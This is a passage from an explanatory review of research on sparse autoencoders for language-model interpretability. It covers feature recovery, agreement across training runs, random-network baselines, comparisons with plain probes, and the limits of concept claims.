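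They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing a rare feature hardly changes the average reconstruction error, so minimizing that error favors common features.

The artificial data may be harder to separate into features than real activations because they have one active feature for every five dimensions, while the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues later trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B typically had 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. But the artificial features are independent, which makes them easier to separate than real ones.

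### Agreement between training runs

For real activations the true features are unknown, but we can check whether separate runs find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They matched the features of the two runs one to one to maximise the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

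For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two runs shared 42% of about 32,000 features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one run appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear and accurate descriptions, so a single run misses interpretable features. Runs shared more features when trained longer and fewer when the dictionary was larger. Autoencoders with the sparsity penalty shared more features across runs than TopK ones, even though TopK did better in the artificial test.

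Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, though most reappeared either almost always or almost never. The stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens, against 0.18% for the unstable ones. To compensate, they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

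Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy similar subspaces, so different runs may give different axes for the same region. Linear autoencoders have the same ambiguity. This similarity is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the unstable features effectively span about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space, and two subspaces that large must overlap substantially. The defence also concerns average importance, and a rare feature with little average effect can still matter greatly to someone looking for a rare behaviour.

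### Whether the features are basic units

Leask and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's dictionary of features can be complete and its features indivisible. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary of 768. Other features overlapped with similar ones in the smaller dictionary and made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the similar ones.

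One way to test whether features have parts is to train a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder columns of a first one. In one experiment, the second autoencoder described each of 49,152 columns with about four of 2,304 "meta-features". The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

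The first experiment is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The second is less conclusive because the meta-features explained only 55% of the variance of the columns. The second autoencoder also has the same weaknesses as the first, so its parts may not be basic either. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether basic units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

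### Random networks and random dictionaries

Readable descriptions of an autoencoder's features do not by themselves show that it has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe a sample of the features. They then measured how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. When each token received fresh random noise in place of its usual input vector, the scores fell to near chance.

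The nature of text is a likely reason that autoencoders find readable features even in random networks. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve this sparsity, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word without any learned computation. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess in which trained networks gave much better features than random ones. Trained networks therefore contain structure that random ones lack, but the scores given to feature descriptions are a poor test of it.

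Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but restricted the autoencoder. The table shows results for autoencoders with 160 active features on Gemma-2-2B. The explained variance comes from an autoencoder design called JumpReLU, and the editing score from one called BatchTopK. The editing score measures whether changing the autoencoder's code can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering others.

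| Decoder directions | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | about 0.72 |
| Within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of random directions | 0.79 | about 0.73 |
| Fixed at random | 0.58 | about 0.6 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, but they stress that they are criticizing the tests, not sparse autoencoders as such. The middle row is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it looks, because a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder was also free to train. Results were clearly worse when the directions were fixed completely.

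The same calculation may explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training also leaves the directions near their starting points. If directions from two runs shared a learned component of 0.6 but kept different random components of 0.8, their cosine similarity would be about 0.36, too low to count as the same feature under Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

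### Comparison with plain probes

If sparse autoencoders isolate the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of their features should need less data than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using activations from Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 learned features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

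A simple comparison of many classifiers can favour whichever approach contributes more of them. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to the available methods improved the final result when validation data determined the choice. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked a sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding them didn't improve average performance with few examples or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the sparse features did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

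An earlier positive result seems to have depended partly on a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that combining sparse features from all the tokens in a text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token in 19.6% of tasks. When the ordinary probes also used all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

The comparison is fair for choosing the best classifier, but it tests only indirectly whether the features are real. The autoencoder's code is computed from the activations, so it cannot contain more information about the label than the activations do. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give only a small advantage over an ordinary probe.

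### Where sparse autoencoders have helped

Unlike an ordinary probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples of a concept, so it can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues came across a feature that responds to ungrammatical text and noticed that it often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they judged 25% of the labels wrong. Logistic regression could also expose the wrong labels, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

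Kantamneni and colleagues list other successes. Marks and colleagues used sparse features to find and remove bias in a classifier, and Smith and Brinkmann found unwanted features in a model of human preferences. When labelled data were scarce, Karvonen and colleagues were more effective than other methods at stopping a model from producing a certain kind of code. Each study examines one case in detail, and the rigour of the comparisons varies. The studies support using sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses that other methods can test, which doesn't require a unique or complete dictionary.

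### Claims that a model has or lacks a concept

A convincing description of a learned feature is weak evidence that the model has the concept described. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' features looked like a detector for mentions of living rooms, but it mostly detected an English phrase. It ranked a positive example above a negative one 99% of the time on English text, but only 64% of the time on French translations (chance is 50%). A stronger case for a concept would include tests in new contexts, a comparison with a randomised network, and evidence that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour as expected. Even successful editing doesn't show that the feature is one of the model's own units, since dictionaries close to random directions can score just as well.

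The absence of a feature is even weaker evidence about what the network uses. The concept may be too rare for the autoencoder to learn, another run or a larger dictionary may find it, or the autoencoder may have merged it into more specific features. If we suspect that the network represents a particular concept, we can collect labelled examples and train a probe, which may find the concept even when no single learned feature matches it. But a failed probe doesn't prove that the concept is absent. To verify from a model's features that it will never lie, we would need a complete list of them, and no current theorem or test can show that a list from a real language model is complete.
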